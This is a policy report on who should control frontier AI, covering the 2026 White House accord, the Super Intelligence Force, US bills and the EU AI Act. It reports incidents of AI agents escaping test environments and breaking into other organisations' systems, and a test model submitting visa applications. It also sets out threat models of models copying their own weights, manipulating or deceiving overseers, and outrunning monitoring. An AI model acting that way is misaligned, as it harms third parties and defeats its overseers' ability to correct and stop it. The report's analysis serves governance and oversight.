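# Who should control advanced AI, whether it can be controlled, and how leaders decide

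## What control means and who holds it now

"Control" of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can mean political authority, which is the recognised power to decide whether and how anyone builds an AI system and for whom it works. It can also mean controllability, the engineering question of whether people can direct, correct and stop the system.

Authority over an AI model and the ability to control it can exist separately. Suppose a company trains and owns a model, which then copies itself onto a server that nobody at the company knows about. The company still has full authority over the model but no reliable way to stop it. A different model might carry out every instruction exactly and halt on command, but it would do the same for a thief who copied it or an employee who wanted to use it against the company.

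Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in an interview on 18 November 2026 that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). An accidental transfer would be a failure of controllability, but a deliberate one would be an exercise of authority by whoever made the decision, and better engineering would not prevent it.

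Altman had separated the two questions before. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, described making superintelligence safe as an open research question. It separately called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and of decisions to deploy them. Progress on the research question makes the political one more pressing, because the more exactly a model does what its holder wants, the more it matters who the holder is.

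### The systems in question

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called frontier developers. A model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers train a model by repeatedly running text and practice tasks through it and adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. This takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the work they do, on a scale that few organisations can afford. Running a copy of the finished model takes far less compute, so anyone who obtains the weights can use the model without paying to train it. Much of the practical control over a model therefore depends on who has a copy of its weights.

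A model becomes an agent when someone gives it tools, such as a browser or a command line, and lets it work through a task over many steps. A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* urges attention to "risks that do not originate with malicious humans", citing a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models.

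Alignment is the degree to which a model's aims and behavior match what its developers and users intend. It overlaps with controllability, but a model can have one without the other. A badly aligned model may still be controllable if people notice the problem and can retrain the model or shut it down. If a well-aligned model is hard to stop, its users may never find out, because they never need to stop it.

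As of December 2026, the strongest models can often finish a programming job that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they do part of the work of AI research. Fortune (2026) reported in September that several teams inside OpenAI had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. In mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, though more experiments need not mean proportionally more discoveries.

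Developers have unreleased models that are more capable than the ones they sell. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the developers' own employees consider some of these models too unsafe to release. Internal deployment, a developer's own use of such a model, can begin well before the public learns that the model exists, so a judgment about control based only on released products will be out of date.

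### Superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human ability at virtually all intellectual tasks. Altman and Brockman still describe it as a future development in their OpenAI statement of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*.

"Super Intelligence" is the US government's official name for AI of every kind. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt it, after arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the new term keeps the meaning "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law. The U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. § 9401*) defines AI as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans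 and can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which plausibly includes an ordinary spam filter.

American officials who speak of regulating or promoting Super Intelligence are therefore talking about AI in general, and a ban on superintelligence would not affect most of what the government calls Super Intelligence. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress, which could bring the meanings of the two terms closer together or move them further apart. Existing statutes and contracts keep the old wording in the meantime.

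### Who holds which lever

No single body controls advanced AI at the end of 2026. Several kinds of actor each hold something that the others need.

| Holder | What they decide | Where their power stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developers | What to train, who inside the company uses it, whether to release it, who may see the weights | They need chips and electricity from others, and they answer to the law |
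| Chip makers and cloud firms | Who can buy or rent compute | They cannot undo training that has already happened |
| Governments | Laws, what the state buys, which chips may leave the country | They depend heavily on developers for knowledge of unreleased models |
| Users | What they ask a model to do and which product they pay for | They can stop their own use and nobody else's |
| Holders of open-weight copies | Everything about their own copy, including whether to strip out its safeguards | They need far more compute to train a successor |

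An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. Some companies appear in more than one row. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing power and trains frontier models.

Developers have the most ways to control advanced AI, and in the United States they have faced few legal constraints. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) described development as taking place in the private sector with very little government oversight. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas.) The only binding federal rule specifically for frontier development was an order by President Joe Biden that required companies to share safety test results. The Trump administration reversed it in January 2025.

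The US government has much larger powers in reserve. Under the Defense Production Act, the executive can compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and can control the distribution of essential materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a president might use the act to claim so much of the country's compute that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model, even though the companies would remain nominally private. The threat is real, though it is disputed whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts.

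Developers also depend on governments. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that without government help, developers may be unable to keep determined foreign states from stealing model weights. A developer may therefore rely partly on a state to protect its most valuable asset, even though that state could also take the asset over.

The US government also lists "Lead the World in AI" first among its top priorities, on the website where the White House published its fact sheet on the new name, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Trump put Clayton in charge of a task force to coordinate federal work on keeping the US lead in AI.

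### One model from training to release

The levers matter at different moments, which an example can show. An American company trains an imagined frontier model in 2026 and eventually sells it. In this example, someone "can stop" the model if they have the right and the ordinary means to halt it, for instance by cutting off its computers. Whether those means would work against a model that resisted is a question of controllability.

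Before training starts, the developer has to secure computing power. A chip maker or cloud firm can refuse to supply it, though that would mean turning away a very large customer. The federal government can restrict chip supply, and does so mainly for buyers abroad, but it does not require a licence for the training run itself.

Once the training run is under way, the developer can halt it at any time. Whether it does so depends on what its staff know about the model's abilities, which they learn by testing it at intervals. Under the companies' safety frameworks, as Hastings-Woodhouse summarised them in September 2025, OpenAI was to test after every doubling of "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Anthropic was to test after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold one. The companies chose those intervals themselves. A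 model could gain an unexpected ability between tests, and a wider interval makes that more likely.

In the next stage, internal deployment, employees use the model to write code and run experiments, perhaps including some that help build its successor. The developer is still the only party able to stop the model day to day. According to Fortune, OpenAI stresses that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. This is a claim about who has authority, and it doesn't address how well those people can follow what the agents are doing.

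Serious harm could come at this stage, before any customer has used the model. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that an outsider could steal the weights, or employees could misuse the model. The model could also copy its own weights off the company's hardware, manipulate the people overseeing it, or speed up research until they could no longer monitor it. The analysis does not estimate how likely each of these is. Because they could all happen before release, an outside inspection just before release could be too late to prevent them.

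In the United States, outside scrutiny comes mostly just before release. Trump signed an order in June 2026 that asks companies to voluntarily give the government a month of access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* adds that the government's benchmarking of the models will be secret. Officials who found something alarming could warn the company, press it to wait or turn to other laws, but early access alone does not give them the power to block a release. That fits the opening statement of purpose in the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), where Trump credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle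 the industry with "overly burdensome regulation".

Who can stop a model after its release depends on how the developer released it. If customers reach it through the developer's servers, the developer can suspend an account or withdraw the model. Foreign governments can block it from their own markets, and customers can stop using it.

Military use is an exception. In another directive of June 2026, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company or other entity can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system on which American forces depend, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Commanders do not want a supplier to switch off equipment during an operation, but the same rule could delay a developer trying to correct a dangerous fault. Because the rule determines who may switch a system off, it also affects whether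 the system can be controlled.

If the developer instead publishes the weights, it gives up the power to recall them. Each holder can delete their copy, and a government can punish people for using theirs, but nobody can be sure of finding every copy. Theft has much the same result, except that the developer may not know it has happened.

### The five answers

People who accept this description of the present still disagree about who should hold the levers. They give five main answers:

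- Leave control with the companies, under voluntary agreements. Vice President JD Vance spoke for this view in September 2026, when he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported.
- License and inspect the companies. OpenAI's leaders proposed a version of this in 2023: an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment above a certain level of capability.
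- Have governments run development themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse works out how such a project might be made safer, without taking a position on whether it should exist.
- Forbid superintelligence until people can control it, while continuing to build AI tools that stay below that level.
- Spread control widely. OpenAI argues for a balance of power in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest, and in which individuals have broad access to the tools they use.

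The answers can be combined, and one company, OpenAI, has endorsed parts of several. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's November proposal that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people and put safeguards in place before each advance. This proposal could operate under voluntary agreements or a licensing law.

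The choice among them depends largely on a few disagreements. One is whether people can control a system more capable than they are. Someone who thinks they cannot has a strong reason to forbid superintelligence, whoever builds it. Another is what evidence would show that a model is under control, since an inspector with no reliable test can only check paperwork. People also disagree about whether rival companies and states would keep to common limits. The less they trust rivals to do so, the more they think a company or country would lose by holding back alone. The last disagreement is about who would restrain whoever controls the AI. This concern is most serious for a single government project, but it also applies to a handful of powerful companies. Most of the presidents, ministers and legislators who have to choose cannot judge the technology for themselves, and they may have to act while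 the specialists advising them still disagree.

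## The case for leaving control with companies under voluntary agreements

The case for leaving AI with the companies is largely that political control would be worse. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours free markets, argues this in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When he wrote it in June, state ownership had support in both American parties. Senator Bernie Sanders had argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies. News reports had described early talks between senior Trump officials and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about the government acquiring shares or taking part of the profits.

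Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and the share or profit deals "soft". He rejects both because he thinks they start from the mistaken idea that AI is "too important to be left to competitive markets and decentralized experimentation".

Thierer's main reason is that markets are "a discovery process", an idea usually associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Nobody knows in advance which models, products and business plans will work. Firms find out by trying them, and those that guess wrong lose money. A government that co-owned AI systems would have to decide, without the information that competition produces, which firms deserved support and which technical solutions to develop.

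Competition should also push the firms to be careful. A company whose agent deletes a customer's files can expect to lose that customer to a rival with a more dependable product. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said at the White House in September that "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

On this view, central control would also slow the country down and invite abuse. Thierer argues that government ownership or central control of communications technology has harmed innovation, national competitiveness, speech and freedom. A government that ran the main AI systems could favour friendly firms or influence what the systems tell people. Vance's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them fits this outlook.

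The argument about picking winners is strong against state ownership, but an inspector can check a model for a particular danger without picking a winner. Thierer himself accepts broad-based taxes and "generally applicable regulations", meaning rules that bind businesses in general. The argument from competition works best when the person harmed is a customer. If a model breaks into the computers of a firm that never bought it, that firm can't respond by taking its business elsewhere.

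### The accord of 29 September

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

On 29 September Trump met the companies' leaders at the White House. He signed an executive order that day on the name "Super Intelligence", but it put no safety duty on developers. The safety commitments are in a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text and one of signatures. Trump published it on Truth Social, his social network.

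Six executives signed with him: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Huang. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Both companies rent computing power to frontier developers and train their own models.

Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

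- Internal controls that track a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep the model from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
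- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company acts on them.

Large banks organise their financial controls in much the same way. The accord also applies to training, so as written it covers dangers that arise before release.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and committed to them in the meantime. The accord has no penalties or timetable, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

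Supporters of the accord disagree about what it is for. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this as a sign that Sacks thought the job was done. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". For someone who shares Amodei's view, voluntary commitments are a way to learn what a later law should contain.

### The Super Intelligence Force

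On 4 October, Trump followed up the accord by announcing the Super Intelligence Force, the task force he put under Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Three other officials lead it with Clayton: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

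The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, at its first official meeting. That gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The period ends in mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, the members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". The last seems to include both whether people can control a model and who answers for it when they can't.

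Michael's task is to build a system for developers to report incidents, so the government hears early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports these details and cites a White House account that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

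The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

The Force has since set one of the dates the accord left out, giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That is about six weeks before the 120 days run out, so companies will be choosing their auditors while the Force is still settling its policy. It is also unclear how much an auditor could establish about a model.

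### Who can stop a release

The accord lets developers decide whether to release their models. The government's formal role in that decision is the month of voluntary early access it gets under Trump's June order. The order also encourages developers to give some operators of critical infrastructure the same access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order's stated policy is to promote innovation and security by "working collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026).

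In practice officials may have more say than that. Hashim and colleagues discuss a Senate bill that would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model, and say it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, companies already treat the government's view as something close to permission.

It is hard to find a legal basis for such a veto. Hashim and colleagues mention it only in passing and name no law, and the June order cannot be the source because it contains only requests. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were still seeking a power to block unsafe models in September. They would have had less reason to do so if officials clearly had that power already. However, Hashim (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that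 a draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. That implies that current law offers some means of preventing one, though they may fall well short of a general power to approve models.

The most likely explanation is informal pressure. The officials who ask for early access belong to a government that also buys software, restricts chip exports and opens investigations. A developer that learns they are worried about a model has good reason to wait, even if the law doesn't require it. The legal publication Lawfare titled its analysis of the June order "AI Governance by Phone Call", as Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

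Governing this way is quick, and officials can tailor a request to a single model without waiting for Congress. But a company that thinks the officials are wrong has no published standard to cite and probably no formal decision to appeal. This is awkward for anyone who supports the policy for Thierer's reasons, because he objects to government control through "top-down plans and pressure", and an unwritten approval system relies on pressure.

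### Whether the promises will hold

As Stan points out, the Force has no statutory authority and no budget. It cannot fine a developer that ignores the December deadline or order it to comply. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety. In May, before the Force existed, he said that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate", in a statement published by Hardin (2026) in *White House working group on AI*. CGTN (2026) reports that he welcomed the June order as a step in the right direction but said that voluntary frameworks were not enough and that the government must be able to block dangerous releases.

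Defenders can reply that the Force's members bring the powers of their own offices. Ferguson has already used his at the FTC, which is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. In early October, Stan reported that formal demands would probably follow within weeks. The FTC has long used a law against deceptive business practices to pursue companies that break their published privacy promises. It might try to treat a broken safety promise the same way, which would give the accord some legal force. No court has tested this idea on the accord.

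The same investigation creates a problem for incident reporting. The Force wants companies to tell the government early and fully when a model misbehaves, but one of its leaders is investigating two of the signatories over that kind of misbehaviour. A company's lawyers will reasonably ask whether Ferguson's agency could use a frank report against it. In American aviation, pilots' confidential safety reports go to NASA, which does not punish pilots. Michael's reporting system would probably need a similar separation between collecting reports and punishing companies.

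METR's inclusion matters too, because the accord relies on outside evaluators and few organisations have the skill to do the work. The FTC may have good grounds for looking into METR, but doing so may make other evaluators more reluctant to take part in risky tests.

According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, it is direct evidence that companies can fail to police themselves even when their own staff see a danger. An outside auditor and an independent board committee could help, since both can take a warning past the executives who dismissed it, but only if the board is then willing to delay a product.

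Around the same time, Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That suggests a company can accept some commercial cost for safety, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in the meantime.

The argument that officials know too little about AI to write good rules poses a problem for voluntary agreements, because officials may also know too little to tell whether companies are keeping their promises. Reports and audits could give them some of that knowledge if companies disclose bad results as well as good ones.

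### An industry body

Some defenders of the voluntary approach want companies to do more than make pledges. Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Companies in such a body write common rules and check one another's compliance.

This would answer part of the complaint about ignorance, because the people writing the rules would know the technology and could revise them faster than Congress revises a law. The members would also have a selfish reason to be strict, since a disaster at one company could bring harsh legislation on all of them.

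Clayton knows the model from finance. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that examines stockbrokers, writes rules for them and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA.

An AI body without such a law behind it would have far less leverage over companies. Microsoft and Amazon turned down a one-page accord that carried no penalties, and they could turn down membership as easily. No European company signed the accord, though Stan says none was asked to. The administration could put some pressure on companies on its own, for example by buying AI only from members, but that would do little to restrain a developer with many other customers. If Congress made membership compulsory, the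 arrangement would come close to licensing, with the companies writing the first draft of the rules.

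## The case for licensing and inspecting the companies

Supporters of licensing would leave frontier models in private hands but give a public authority the power to test them and refuse to license them. The United States already treats medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors this way. A drug company runs its own trials but can't sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration reviews the results and approves it. An aircraft maker needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration for each new design. A power company needs a licence to run a reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at the plant.

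In all these industries, a company has to produce evidence of safety before it can get permission to go ahead. In the United States, however, an AI developer may release a model whose dangers nobody has measured, and an official who wants to stop it has to find both evidence of harm and a law that applies.

The main reason for shifting that burden is that a model can hurt people who never bought it. In November, Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained that AI companies set their own rules even as their models "hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had made a similar case to Senate leaders in September, in a letter that Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute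 for Family Studies also signed. The signatories wanted binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and outside examination of models before internal deployment as well as before release (ARI et al., 2026).

Some company leaders want a law too. Dario Amodei called for federal legislation in *We must pace the frontier*. Pacing means holding the growth of AI capability to a rate that safeguards can keep up with. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, but a law can slow all the companies it covers at once.

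### The bills in Congress

Jacobs is preparing the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. The bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work. The government could fine violators and, in an emergency, stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger".

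Senator Adam Schiff, also a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, he described it as oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI *development*, which suggests he is interested in what happens before AI systems are released. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already praised the idea of putting independent monitors, similar to the inspectors at nuclear plants, inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks.

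The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it. As introduced, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license private "independent verification organizations" to check the developers.

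A developer would have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights, or copying them out
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control over a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The last excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. Otherwise a developer would have to file a report every time such an evaluation succeeded. An agent that left its test environment and entered a stranger's computers would probably count as a loss of control.

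The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the same two members released in June. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) notes that they turned its core into a bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. They also seem to have changed which developers are covered. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue. The July bill bases coverage on spending on AI research and development, according to a sponsor quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. That should cover a well-funded laboratory that trains powerful models but has nothing to sell yet.

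Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own, and the European Union's AI Act is already in force.

| Proposal or law | Who checks models | Who can stop one | Effect on state law | Stage in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act | Outside reviewers | The federal government, in an emergency | States may go further | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a federal licence | No agency, in the June draft it grew from | A single national standard; the June draft froze state laws for three years | Introduced in July; main rules due 180 days after it becomes law |
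| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The federal government, above a high threshold of harm | Overrides some state laws | Under revision |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission, within the EU market | Not applicable | Enforceable since 2 August |

When a regulator is slow or undecided, a licensing requirement keeps the model off the market, whereas an inspector's emergency power to stop a model leaves it in use until the regulator decides. IAPP's *A view from DC* observed that the June draft relied on private audits after training rather than licensing.

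Other bills come closer to the way the FDA works. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Senate bill that Hashim and colleagues discussed would require federal approval before release, as the FDA does.

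Governments could go further and limit the growth of AI capability. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, to track how much of the research that produces more capable AI systems is done by AI. That would give officials early warning, but a cap would also require an agreed measure of capability.

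### One model under the SAFE AI Act

Suppose an American company is preparing to sell a new model that can run for days as an agent. Under the SAFE AI Act, the company would need a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers it looks for and what it does if it finds them. Most large developers already have such documents, but they can rewrite them at will. If the law required a framework, a company that broke its commitments could be breaking the law.

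Outside reviewers would then check the company's work. Maloy says developers should show "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use". The reviewers might find the model unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and the company might then add safeguards and go ahead.

Two months after release, a customer's agent gets into a hospital's records system while looking for a file. The company has to report the incident. Officials can fine the company if it broke a rule, for example by skipping a test its framework called for. Separately, they can stop the model, but only if the danger is serious and immediate. A single break-in might not qualify if the company has already fixed the flaw that allowed it, but a flaw that still lets any customer's agent do the same thing probably would.

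Jacobs's office also promises due process for the companies. The government will want to act within hours, but a company that loses its main product will want a hearing. Other emergency laws often allow a short halt first and a hearing soon after. Meanwhile, a state could enforce stricter rules of its own.

An order to stop also works only if the company can obey it. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Developers still could not shut down copies of open-weight models held by others.

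### How dangerous is dangerous enough

The government's power under an AI safety law depends heavily on the law's test for blocking a model. Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

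A reasonable argument for a high bar is that a vague power to block "unsafe" models would let an administration punish a company it disliked, while a narrow test gives a court something to check. But "imminent" is hard to apply to a model. An evaluator might conclude that a model would probably escape its controls eventually but be unable to say when, and officials who had to prove imminence might then have to wait until it escaped.

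Safety advocates objected loudly. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that passing it could prevent stronger rules later. Anthropic defended its proposals as sensible policies it had promoted since June, but within days said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

OpenAI's plan for federal rules has a different weakness. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a review is only as strong as the agency's staffing. The institute treats liability as the backstop, with developers liable for severe harms and no blanket "safe harbor". Liability works even when inspectors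 miss something, but it would do little to deter a company from a risk so large that the damages would exceed everything it owned.

### Europe's powers

The EU rewrote its AI Act to cover generative models in 2023. OpenAI openly advocated licensing that same year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

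Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need a licence to release a model.

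The act may soon face its first big test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month, after both disclosed testing incidents. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought the act's research exemption put such testing outside the Commission's authority.

The act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A company can argue that this exclusion clearly covers an agent that escaped during a pre-release test. However, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into a real company's computers has reached the real world. The Commission's difficulty is that the companies meant to run their tests in a closed environment. If the model was already on sale when the test took place,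 the case for applying the exclusion looks much weaker.

The outcome also matters to American legislators. If the exemption covers these incidents, a law can impose heavy fines for harm a model does to customers but barely cover harm it does to strangers during development. Whatever the Commission decides, its orders to restrict a model apply to the European market, and a model used only in a developer's San Francisco offices may never enter that market.

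### Congress or the states

In the United States, the states have acted before Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't give the state a general power to approve models. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill shortly before the June draft appeared in Congress, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

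Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. A federal "floor" sets a minimum and lets states demand more, while a "ceiling" stops them from demanding more.

Those who want Congress to take charge argue that AI is too closely tied to national security and foreign relations to leave to the states (Arnold and Amdur, 2026, *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*). States have no spy agencies to tell them which foreign governments are trying to steal a model's weights, and they can't negotiate limits with China. State regulation also raises a problem of legitimacy, because developers usually won't train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rules for people who can't vote there.

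Defenders of state laws answer that Congress has passed nothing comparable. A weak federal law that overrides state laws could leave the public less protected than no federal law at all. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, used this argument against the three-year freeze in the June draft, saying a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Maloy, though a Republican, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

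The dispute has shaped the bills from the start. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept pre-emption, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in cybersecurity. A floor seems safer while nobody knows how well a new federal regulator will perform, because states can make up for its failures. The case for a ceiling would get stronger if the regulator proved capable and states imposed conflicting duties.

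### Would the regulator work?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This is called regulatory capture, and it could happen in AI in many ways. Large developers can afford compliance departments that a new rival can't. They also know more than anyone else about the technology, so officials ask them what the rules should be. Some of those officials will later want jobs at these companies. It is reasonable to be suspicious when OpenAI advocates licensing or Anthropic drafts a bill.

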